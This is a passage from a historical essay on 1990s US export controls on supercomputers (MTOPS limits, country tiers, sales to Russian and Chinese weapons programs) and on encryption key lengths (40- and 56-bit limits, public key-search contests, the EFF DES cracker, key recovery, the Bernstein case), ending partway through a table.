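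Goodman and colleagues used the three premises described earlier, on military need, foreign capability and controllability, to derive a range within which a limit could work.

The bottom of the range is the performance of the best computer a country of concern can get regardless of controls. The country may build the computer itself or buy a Western model that has become impossible to track.

The top of the range depends on what military users need. For each use, the study asked practitioners for the smallest computer that would do the job acceptably, and looked up its CTP. The answer often depended on how soon the result was needed. Breaking a code may be worthless if it takes more than 24 hours, and a missile warning has to arrive within seconds. A limit should be no higher than the lowest CTP among the important uses that remain above the bottom of the range.

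Both bounds move because the computing power needed for a given task tends to fall as programmers find better methods, while the performance of uncontrollable computers rises quickly. The range between them therefore closes unless new, more demanding tasks appear.

For mid-1995, the authors put the bottom of the range, the level below which computers could not be controlled, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of military uses, mainly research and development, began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. The second group included detailed weather forecasts for military operations, battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles. A workable limit was therefore possible at the time, but the authors expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. At a steady rate of growth,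 it would pass 10,000 in about 1998.

They offered three ways to choose a figure within the range. A cautious government could set the limit near the bottom, to control as much as it was able to. A government could instead set the limit just below the next important military use, since blocking weaker machines would gain it nothing. Or it could give up controlling computers for a few military uses if those uses fell in a part of the range where exporters had a large market.

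### What makes a computer uncontrollable

No single figure separates controllable computers from uncontrollable ones. Goodman and colleagues considered several properties that affect how hard a computer is to track.

Small machines are easier to move, and they don't need the special rooms, power supplies or liquid cooling that reveal a large installation. Price determines how many customers there are. University and corporate departments could often approve purchases below about half a million dollars themselves, so the market was much larger under that price. A manufacturer can easily keep track of a dozen machines, but companies' estimates of when tracking becomes impractical ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand. Sales through dealers make tracking harder because no single company follows the machine from factory to user.

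Upgrades were the most direct way around a limit. A customer could buy a basic server that fell below the limit, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and later add processor boards until it matched a model that was well above the limit and cost over a million dollars. The Cray CS6400, which could hold up to 64 processors, accepted new ones without being turned off. Customers could install the processors without the manufacturer's technicians, so the manufacturer might never find out.

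The study also assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when owners began replacing it and a second-hand market developed. It judged the CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge to be the most powerful uncontrollable systems of mid-1995. Cray and Silicon Graphics were still confident that they knew where nearly all of these machines were, though not how many processors each now contained. "Uncontrollable" therefore meant that control had become unreliable and expensive, not that it was impossible.

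Computers built in Russia, China and India did not determine the bottom of the range. Engineers there could once outperform uncontrollable Western machines by combining many processors, but by 1995 Western companies were also combining processors in ordinary commercial servers, with faster chips.

### Four tiers of countries

Clinton announced new computer controls in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. They sorted countries into four tiers, as GAO describes.

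| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never, though exporters had to keep records |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Southeast Asia and Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers or weapons programs; above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
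| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

The 2,000 limit that the administration had announced in 1993 became law 28 months later, but it no longer defined a supercomputer. It now marked the level at which the buyer's identity began to matter in tier 3.

The civilian limit of 7,000 matched the study's first group of military uses. The military limit of 2,000 did not follow from the study, because it was far below the level that Goodman and colleagues already considered uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. A low limit for military buyers can still do some good, but only if somebody identifies those buyers. A government can then punish an American company for selling directly to a weapons laboratory, even if similar machines are easy to find elsewhere.

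The new rules made exporters responsible for deciding whether a buyer was civilian. A company could sell a 5,000-MTOPS machine to Russia without asking the government if it decided that the buyer was. Export licenses approved for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports of the machines rose from 301 to 3,330. The 1995 export figure covers machines above 1,500 MTOPS, but the 1997 figure covers only those of at least 2,000.

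Most of these computers went to allies. From January 1996 to September 1997, tier 1 countries bought 72 percent of them and tier 3 countries less than 6 percent, or 220 machines. Of those 220, China bought 77 and Russia 28.

### Sales to weapons laboratories

News emerged in October 1996 that the administration was considering an application from Hewlett-Packard to sell a powerful computer to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The administration rejected it, along with a similar one from IBM. In February 1997 the Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several American computers anyway.

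The computers came from Silicon Graphics and had gone to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. Johnston cites press reports that put them at about 4,500 MTOPS, so the company could have sold them to a civilian buyer without a license but needed a license to sell them to a weapons laboratory. Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia.

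Silicon Graphics said the customer had told it the machines were for environmental science. The customer had used its formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute of Technical Physics. The company's chief executive, Edward McCracken, who had personally pressed Clinton to relax the controls in 1993, admitted "serious judgmental errors." The mistake was avoidable, because a 1995 Commerce Department handbook and the institute's own website both listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility.

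An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 counts of violating export law and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. GAO reports that 17 computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

In another case, a Hong Kong reseller of Sun Microsystems computers sold one to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in December 1996. The machine changed hands before delivery and went to an address in Changsha in March 1997. Chinese officials later told the US embassy that the real buyer was a company with military ties, that the "institute" named on the paperwork did not exist, and that Sun had known about the military connection. The computer came back to the United States that November. Hong Kong was a convenient place to begin such a sale because it was in tier 2, while mainland China was in tier 3.

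The system failed in these cases because it relied on companies to recognize military customers, when the companies had less information than the government and a financial interest in not recognizing them. The Russian sales were ordinary exports by large American companies, and nobody had to smuggle or secretly upgrade a machine. The failures don't show that the numerical limits were wrong.

### Congress puts a number into law

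Congress responded in the defense authorization act that Clinton signed on November 18, 1997. Exporters now had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had ten days to review each sale, and if any of them objected, the exporter had to apply for a license. The president also had to give Congress 180 days' notice before changing the threshold and 120 days' notice before changing the list of tier 3 countries, according to Johnston. The administration objected strongly but dropped its veto threat.

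The ten-day review partly fixed the weakness that the Russian sales had exposed, since officials with access to intelligence would now see the buyer's name. The 180-day notice period made the limit slower to adjust. If performance doubles every 18 months, it grows by about 26 percent in 180 days, so any new limit would be that far out of date by the time it took effect.

The law also required Commerce to check every such computer after delivery. An inspector could confirm where the computer was, but not how it was being used. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide a computer's use and that the inspectors had no training in computers. China had not allowed any of these visits before June 1998, when it agreed to some.

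### The auditors' objections

GAO published two reports on the computer controls in September 1998. It mainly criticized the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues for calling computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable without enough evidence. They had not estimated the cost of controlling the machines, and some of their tests were vague, such as a range from 200 machines to several thousand.

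The study's sponsors had also asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, but the study described only American uses. GAO considered this a serious gap, because a computer that an American laboratory needs may be useless to a country without the right data or expertise, while a less advanced program might benefit from a weaker computer. The administration raised the limits without this assessment. A former Defense Department official said that nobody had asked his department for a threat assessment.

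Goodman, the principal author, told GAO that the US government did not systematically collect information on foreign military computing, so there was too little for the assessment. The 1995 study had acknowledged this weakness and recommended gathering better data. The 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, used the same method and still found that officials had provided little information on the subject. It also discussed dealing with upgrades by licensing each computer according to the most powerful configuration it could reach. GAO cited this as evidence that some of the supposedly uncontrollable machines could be controlled.

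The argument over availability was partly about its definition. GAO's companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), examined whether tier 3 countries could buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction, and concluded that they could not. American companies dominated the market, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. American exporters reported no tier 3 sales lost to foreign competitors. China's own machines were believed to reach about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000. The Commerce Department replied that this definition of availability was a "Cold War concept" and that what mattered was how many machines were in use worldwide, whoever had made them.

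GAO was right that the administration had little evidence, and Commerce gave GAO no documents to support the claim of a huge installed base. But the dominance of American manufacturers does not show that they could track their products after selling them through dealers. GAO's count of 3,330 exports in a year is within the range at which companies had said tracking becomes impractical, although that total covers several manufacturers.

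Buyers could clearly evade the limit by upgrading computers after purchase, but the evidence conflicts on how often they did. Johnston cites a June 1997 report that China had hundreds of American computers above 2,000 MTOPS, many more than the official export figures showed, because buyers had ordered machines of about 1,900 MTOPS and added boards. When GAO asked government agencies about such violations, they provided no evidence of any.

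An Energy Department study of June 1998 supplied some of the missing analysis for nuclear weapons. It found that fast computers would help China's program most, especially if nuclear tests were banned and designers had to rely on simulation. India and Pakistan, which had tested weapons that May, might now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A country new to nuclear weapons could design a simple one with personal computers.

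These findings supported GAO's argument that officials should have studied the buyers before raising the limits. They also weakened the case for lower limits, because the whole range that India and Pakistan could use was below the level Goodman and colleagues had considered uncontrollable in 1995. If that judgment was right, the two bounds had already crossed for those countries' programs.

### The Cox committee on China's computers

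A House select committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox examined the computer sales as part of a wider investigation of technology transfers to China. In the public version of its report, released in May 1999, the committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. It estimated that China might have received 603 American machines above 2,000 MTOPS since 1996, most of them without a license. The total included 434 that exporters planned to ship in the first nine months of 1998, compared with 123 in all of 1997. About 77 percent of the American machines exported to China were below 4,000 MTOPS.

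The committee found that American officials could do little to verify how Chinese buyers used the computers. Under the June 1998 agreement, China treated inspection requests as non-binding, insisted that its own ministry conduct the inspections, and refused to allow them more than six months after a computer arrived. By mid-November only one inspection had taken place.

The committee was less certain about what the computers could do for Chinese weapons designers, and acknowledged that information about how China used them was limited. Complete three-dimensional simulations of a nuclear explosion, which the committee considered critical for assessing major changes to a warhead without testing, required a million MTOPS or more, a hundred times the rating of the most powerful American computers exported to China. Machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS could run two-dimensional simulations, which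 might help China use the warhead designs that the committee believed it had stolen. But the committee said the machines' precise value for this work was unclear.

The committee also found that America's nuclear weapons laboratories did not measure their own computers in MTOPS. One had let foreign nationals use a machine rated well above the export threshold. The law can treat giving a foreign visitor access to controlled technology as an export, but the laboratory had never obtained a license.

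## Encryption key-length limits, 1992 to 2000

While the Clinton administration was raising the limits on computers, it was arguing with the software industry over encryption. The limit there was on key length, the number of bits in the secret number used to scramble and unscramble a message. Officials could check key length without the weights and conventions that complicated the computer measures. But a longer key, unlike a faster computer, adds almost nothing to the maker's costs. Encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, as Blaze, Diffie and colleagues pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996). American companies and programmers anywhere else could easily have exceeded the limit.

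### Why encryption was a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption exports through the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that cryptography in the years after the Second World War was, like nuclear energy, almost entirely a military technology. The few companies that made cipher machines sold them mainly to governments, so officials put all cryptography on the list, whatever its purpose.

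Civilian demand for encryption grew from the 1970s. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM-developed cipher with a 56-bit key, to protect its own unclassified data, and banks came to rely on it too. Academics had meanwhile invented public-key cryptography, which lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Computers also need cryptography to exchange orders and payments securely without human help. Despite these civilian uses, cryptography stayed on the Munitions List.

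Munitions licensing was mostly a practical problem for software companies. Each license named a product and a customer and could take months to approve, but companies that sold through dealers often did not know who their customers were. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and consider whether comparable products were available abroad, while the State Department, which handled munitions licenses, had to do neither. The Munitions List also covered broad categories of product, whereas Commerce defined items by their performance. A key-length limit therefore partly relaxed a much wider control by letting products below the limit move to Commerce's list.

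Diffie and Landau compare limiting encryption by key length to sorting guns by caliber, on the theory that small arms have civilian uses and artillery does not. They think the analogy fails because a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing, since companies had to describe their products in detail to get permission to export them. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would reduce what they could read in the long run. They were trying to gain time, so it would be unfair to call the limit a failure merely because it ended.

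### The 1992 agreement

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, agreed to quick export approval for software with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council describes this as an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Diffie and Landau say the agreement was with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. RSA had a large stake in it because the two approved ciphers, RC2 and RC4, were its trade secrets.

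The State Department attached conditions that blocked the obvious ways to get more than 40 bits of protection from 40-bit ciphers. A program could contain both ciphers but could not encrypt the same data with both. It had to prevent users and other programs from altering the encryption or lengthening the keys. If it used public-key cryptography to exchange its secret keys, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than secret ones because attackers can break them without trying every possibility.

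A company proved that its product complied by encrypting test data with a key the State Department supplied and sending back the result. If the result was correct, the product moved to the Commerce Department's list automatically. The State Department published these rules in its own newsletter rather than the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

Some exceptions had no key limit. Products built only for banking could use encryption of any strength, and American-controlled companies abroad could generally get licenses to use stronger products themselves.

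### The strength of a 40-bit key

A key of k bits has 2^k possible values. Someone who tries them one after another will, on average, find the right one halfway through, so at r keys per second a brute-force search takes

average time = 2^(k−1) / r.

The table uses this formula with a rate of a million keys per second. *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (Curtin and Dolske, 1998) reports that an ordinary 200-megahertz Pentium computer could test DES keys at about that rate in 1997.

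| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 1 million keys per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6.4 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 1,140 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | About 292,000 years |

A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, each added bit offsets 18 months of progress, and the 16 extra bits offset 24 years.

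Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month, which made such keys too weak to protect a company's product plans or personnel files. They doubt that the limit pleased the NSA either. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording, which it cannot do if the message is unreadable. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, the agency could easily have broken any single message but would have had great trouble choosing which ones to record.

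### The public key searches

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a member of the cypherpunks mailing list, published a recording of an encrypted session from the Netscape web browser and challenged others to decrypt it. The exportable version of the browser kept only 40 bits of each key secret. Damien Doligez, a French researcher, announced the answer in August. He had used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions to search a little more than half the keys in eight days (Doligez 1995, *SSL challenge -- broken*). Another group independently found the same key at almost the same time. When Finney posted a second challenge, about 200 volunteers solved it in 32 hours.

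These searches used borrowed machines, so they cost the participants almost nothing. Netscape argued that breaking a session would still take at least $10,000 worth of computing. In December, *Netscape 40-bit cracking. The new computing benchmark?* (Weld Pond, 1995) relayed a magazine report that a Massachusetts company, Integrated Computing Engines, had broken the encryption with a single $83,000 computer. The company put the cost at $584 per session.

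On January 28, 1997, RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking keys of several lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The decrypted message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg (1997) reports in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he used about 250 idle university workstations.

The search for the 56-bit DES key lasted until June. Curtin and Dolske, who helped lead it, describe a central server that sent blocks of keys to volunteers' computers to test. For most of the search, the server was an outdated personal computer on a 28.8-kilobit modem connection. Up to 14,000 machines took part on a single day, using only their idle time. The organizers worried about the export rules, so they let only people in the United States and Canada download the search software.

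Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, compiled the results of these contests, and most of the figures below come from his list.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time | Share of keys tried | Average keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | Just over half | 850,000 |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% | 4.5 million |
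| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | About a third | 28 million |
| Early 1997 | 48-bit | Up to 5,000 computers at once | 13 days | 58% | 144 million |
| March to June 1997 | 56-bit DES | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | About 90 days | 52% | 4.8 billion |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | 39 days | 88% | 19 billion |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One machine with about 1,500 custom chips | 56 hours | 25% | 89 billion |
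| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine and volunteers' computers | 22 hours | 22% | 199 billion |

The speed of the public searches rose about 234,000-fold in less than three and a half years, enough to offset nearly 18 extra bits of key length. Computers that doubled in power every 18 months would account for a little over two of those bits. The rest came from using more machines, writing better software and building special hardware. A regulator who allowed only for faster computers would have expected the 40-bit limit to weaken far more slowly than it did.

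### The machine of July 1998

As Diffie said at the time, a spy or thief could not use a volunteer search to attack a real secret, because nobody could conceal a vast collaboration on the internet. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that decrypting one message with a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 computers four months, and that the FBI had nothing like those resources.

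The Electronic Frontier Foundation (1998), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, built a machine to refute this argument. A personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips, each containing many small circuits that tested keys in parallel. The chips discarded nearly all the wrong keys, and the computer checked the rest. The design cost $80,000 and the materials $130,000. Fewer than ten people worked on the machine, all part time, and a volunteer wrote the control software in four to five weeks.

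The machine found RSA's key after 56 hours, having tried only a quarter of the possible keys. Its designers had expected a search to take four and a half days on average. At the same speed, a machine built for a 40-bit cipher of similar complexity would need about six seconds on average.

The foundation also objected to testimony from June 1997. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, had asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray computer would take to break one message. Crowell answered, "64 bits, 7,000 years." But a Cray is a general-purpose computer, poorly suited to this job. By the foundation's figures, its own machine would take a little over three years to complete a 64-bit search, 256 times as long as a 56-bit one. Speed rises roughly in line with spending, so $3 million worth of the same hardware would need about 80 days.

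Specialists already knew this. In 1977 Diffie and Martin Hellman had sketched a $20 million machine that would find a DES key every day, and in 1993 Michael Wiener had published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would need three and a half hours. The foundation believed that paper designs had not affected the political debate and that a working machine would.

### How long a key needed to be

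The 1996 report by Blaze and colleagues estimated how long attackers with different budgets would have needed in late 1995 to find a key by trying every possible one. Its seven authors included Diffie and Ronald Rivest, the designer of RC2 and RC4. They assumed that the cipher had no flaws and that doubling the hardware would halve the search time. The better-funded attackers could use off-the-shelf programmable chips or custom chips.

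| Attacker | Budget | Time for a 40-bit key | Time for a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Casual hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 24 seconds, or 0.18 with custom chips | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 |
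| Big company | $10 million | 0.7 seconds, or 0.005 with custom chips | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" recommended keys of at least 90 bits for new systems. Because data often has to stay secret for years, that figure included 14 extra bits to allow for 20 years of growth in computing power, at one bit every 18 months.

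The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the controls, had paid for the meeting behind the report, and the estimates do lean toward overstating the threat. Clayton considers the figures for programmable chips optimistic about their performance, but only by enough to change the required key length by a couple of bits. According to the report, $300,000 of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours on average. Scaled up to the same budget, the foundation's 1998 machine would have needed about 75 hours, or 25 times as long. That difference is equivalent to nearly five bits of key length and would lower the recommendation from 90 bits to about 85, which is still far above both 56 and 40.

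### Ways around the limit

Netscape complied with the limit by making two versions of its browser. The one it sold in the United States could use 128-bit keys, while the one anybody could download had 40-bit encryption, according to *SSL message broken* (Metzger 1995). Most companies disliked this solution. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, that the two versions had to work with each other, and that selling a stronger version at home showed foreign customers that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weaker product everywhere, so the export limit also weakened encryption in the United States, where the law set no limit.

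In 1996 Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, found a compromise. The international edition of its Notes program used 64-bit keys but attached 24 of the bits to each message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The agency then had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while any other attacker had to search for all 64, which meant nearly 17 million times as many possible keys.

Publishing code in books avoided the limits more completely. Philip Zimmermann had written an email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal investigation of him ended without charges. MIT Press printed the program's source code, the instructions a programmer writes, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions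 List* (1996) then explicitly allowed printed source code to be exported without a license, although the same code on a diskette needed one. The bureau reserved the option of controlling scannable print later.

Companies and researchers used the exemption openly. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced that a Swiss company had built a version of PGP from a book, with no technical help from the United States. A Dutch company sold it, according to Nunno's *Encryption Technology* (2001), written for the Congressional Research Service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation published the design of its key-search machine only in a printed book, because it feared that putting the design online would break the law. Belgian researchers began scanning the code from that book, as they explain in COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code*.

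Foreign programmers did not need American books, however. Surveys that Nunno cites found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries in 1997, and more than 800 from 35 countries in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Supporters of the controls did not deny that such products existed, but said few people used them. A count of products does not show how widely they were used, because one cipher in a popular browser would affect more messages than hundreds of specialist programs.

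### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need a license, and in 1995 he sued with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He argued that source code is speech because people read and discuss it, and that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring a license for speech.

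Bernstein won in the federal district court in 1996. By then the government had begun moving encryption to Commerce's list, and the bureau answered his argument in its new rule, saying that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not for any ideas it might convey. In 1997 the district court rejected the new rules too. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one, but that September the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and no higher court settled the question.

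Even a final victory for Bernstein would not have abolished the key-length limit, because his argument covered published source code and most companies sold compiled programs. But a right to publish source code on the internet would have let anyone abroad compile it, and would have removed the distinction between source code printed in a book and source code on a diskette.

### Key recovery as the price of 56 bits

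By 1996 officials wanted more than a low limit on key length. No key length could give an intelligence agency quick access to encrypted data while keeping a business's plans safe from a determined competitor for years. Under the assumptions of Blaze and colleagues, an agency with a $300 million machine can search keys a thousand times as fast as a company with a $300,000 one. If the agency can break a key in an hour, the company can break it in a thousand hours, or about six weeks.

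Key recovery avoided this conflict. A third party holds a spare copy of each key and gives it to the government when the law requires, so the key can be any length. The administration had tried a version of the idea in 1993 with the Clipper chip, an 80-bit encryption device for telephones whose keys two government agencies would hold. Hardly anyone bought it, and in 1994 Matt Blaze found a flaw in the design. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls this the final blow.

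On December 30, 1996, the government moved encryption not designed specifically for military use from the State Department's list to Commerce's, and used the export limit to promote key recovery. Companies could export products with approved key recovery at any key length. They could also export 56-bit products without it if they submitted a business plan for developing or marketing key recovery. Permission lasted six months, and the Bureau of Export Administration renewed it only if the company met the milestones in its plan. The arrangement was to end after two years. For companies that made no such promise, the limit for easily exported mass-market software remained 40 bits.

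A 56-bit product was equally strong whether or not its maker had promised to develop key recovery, so by 1997 the US government was using the limit to bargain over future products.

The president also set aside the usual rules on foreign availability. He determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products, and that a public review of the facts could reveal classified information. The surveys of foreign encryption products therefore had no legal force, whereas for computers the government had to argue about what buyers could get elsewhere, as the dispute between the auditors and the Commerce Department showed.

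Some companies did develop key recovery. Businesses wanted spare keys for stored files, in case an employee lost one or left. They had far less use for spare keys to messages in transit, which the police and the NSA most wanted to read. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a product whose keys the American government could obtain. In the spring of 1998 the commerce secretary, William Daley, said that the policy was right but its implementation had failed.

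### From 56 bits to any length

In September 1998, two months after the foundation's machine broke DES, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. After one government review, a product could go anywhere except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Certain customers could buy products with keys of any length. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998) allowed such sales to banks in specified countries that month, and a rule published in the Federal Register (1998) on December 31 created a wider exception that also covered insurers, health-care providers and online merchants.

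Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the 56-bit change in *New Encryption Regs Fail To Change Debate* (1998) but called the relief limited. Within weeks of the rule's publication, the foundation's machine and the volunteers together found another DES key in 22 hours.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members agreed on common limits in December 1998. They removed controls on encryption products of up to 56 bits, mass-market products of up to 64 bits, and public keys of up to 512 bits, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). This tightened controls for some members, because the common list had until then exempted mass-market encryption software of any strength.

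The three limits differed in how long they stayed secure. DES was already insecure. In 1999, researchers used 292 computers and a Cray to factor a 512-bit number of the kind used in public keys, which took a little over seven months. The 64-bit limit held up better against amateurs. According to distributed.net's *Project RC5*, volunteers took 1,757 days to find a 64-bit key in RSA's contest, finishing in July 2002. Intelligence agencies had much better equipment, so a 64-bit limit might have suited them for some years, but American companies wanted to sell 128-bit products.

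The administration gave way in September 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), in force from January 14, let companies export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned, and companies still had to submit most products for a technical review. The government gave up the limit on strength but could still learn about new products, the second of the two purposes the National Research Council had identified. In October 2000 the bureau removed the remaining distinction between government and private customers, along with a 30-day wait, for the European Union and eight other countries. The 56-bit figure remained in the control list, and much of the world's software still contained the weak export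 ciphers.

### Whether the limit bought time

Kehl and colleagues argue that there was little evidence the controls achieved their stated goals. Strong encryption was available abroad, American companies lost sales, and users of exportable products were poorly protected against criminals. The size of the lost sales is uncertain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute estimated losses of $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, including indirect effects throughout the economy.

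Diffie and Landau also opposed the controls, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, which wanted to sell its computers abroad. Yet they judge that the government's use of export controls was "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of cryptography inside and outside the United States. They write that only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications had cryptographic protection in 2000. The controls were only one cause, because secure systems are also expensive to set up and bring little benefit until nearly everybody uses them. Encryption would probably have spread slowly even without the controls.

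The two views are partly about different users. A foreign government or a careful criminal could get PGP or a foreign product at any time in the 1990s, so the limit did little to stop them. But most people use whatever encryption their software comes with, and the limit had a large effect on them for about eight years. Their traffic matters to an agency that collects messages in bulk, because unprotected messages are easy to sort and the rare encrypted one stands out. While a few good computers in the wrong laboratory could defeat the purpose of a computer limit, the encryption limit could still work despite many such leaks as long as default encryption stayed weak.

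How much intelligence the limits preserved is classified. Some members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearances and heard the government's secret evidence. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them, which suggests that the evidence was real but not strong enough to justify the 1996 limits. The harm to users is easier to see, because a 40-bit key did not protect a customer's bank session from the NSA or, after 1995, from a student with access to a university network.

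### What ended the limits

Participants still disagreed about the cause years later. In a 2014 exchange on a cryptography mailing list, one contributor credited the Bernstein case, which he thought had forced the government to move encryption to the Commerce Department and to free published source code. Trei, who had taken part in the key searches, replied in *On 40-bit encryption* (2014) that there were many factors, but he stressed the demonstrations. He argued that once 40-bit encryption became a laughingstock, foreign customers stopped buying it, and companies had something simple to show their managers and the government.

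The dates give each explanation some support. The government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department after Bernstein's first victory but more than two years before the appeals court ruled, so that ruling cannot explain the move. The 1999 ruling came four months before the administration agreed to loosen the controls, and the new rule let people publish source code online if they notified the government. Fear of losing in a higher court probably explains that part of the rule, but it explains much less about the treatment of finished commercial products, which the case did not cover.

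The key searches mattered because they showed customers that American products legal to export were unsafe. Faster searches did not make the limit useless to the NSA, which wanted keys it could break. If computing speed had been the only difficulty, the government could have raised the limit by a bit or two every few years. Trei recalls that the government raised the limit to 56 bits within a few months of the 1995 key-search demonstration, but the rule came sixteen months later and required key recovery in return.

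That discovery could now lead to lost sales, because dissatisfied customers could buy foreign products instead. Foreign products alone had changed little. Hundreds were already on sale in 1997, but the government had exempted itself from having to consider them.

Commercial pressure fits the sequence of changes best. The government relaxed the limits for banks first, then for insurers, hospitals and online merchants, and finally for all private customers, roughly the order in which businesses came to depend on encrypted networks. In 1999, a bill to relax the controls had 257 co-sponsors, a majority of the House, but five committees had produced conflicting versions and none became law. The administration announced that September that it would relax the controls, while the Justice and Defense Departments were still opposing the bill.

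## How clusters and consumer machines undid the computer limits, from 1999

On July 1, 1999, five weeks after the Cox committee published its report on China, the Clinton administration announced higher computer limits for tier 3 countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that the administration had put off the change since the start of the year to avoid a partisan fight. By the summer, after months of lobbying by computer makers, leading Republicans also wanted the limits raised. Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, had written to the president to demand a revision, and Cox himself had spoken in support of the industry.

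Desktop computers were catching up with the limits. Exporters needed a license to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country, or one above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer there. Desktops with Intel's Pentium III chip reached about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel expected to release chips of more than 5,000 MTOPS the following year.

### Five increases in 31 months

The first increase took effect in August 1999 with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). There were four more by March 2002.

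| In force | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Starting point |
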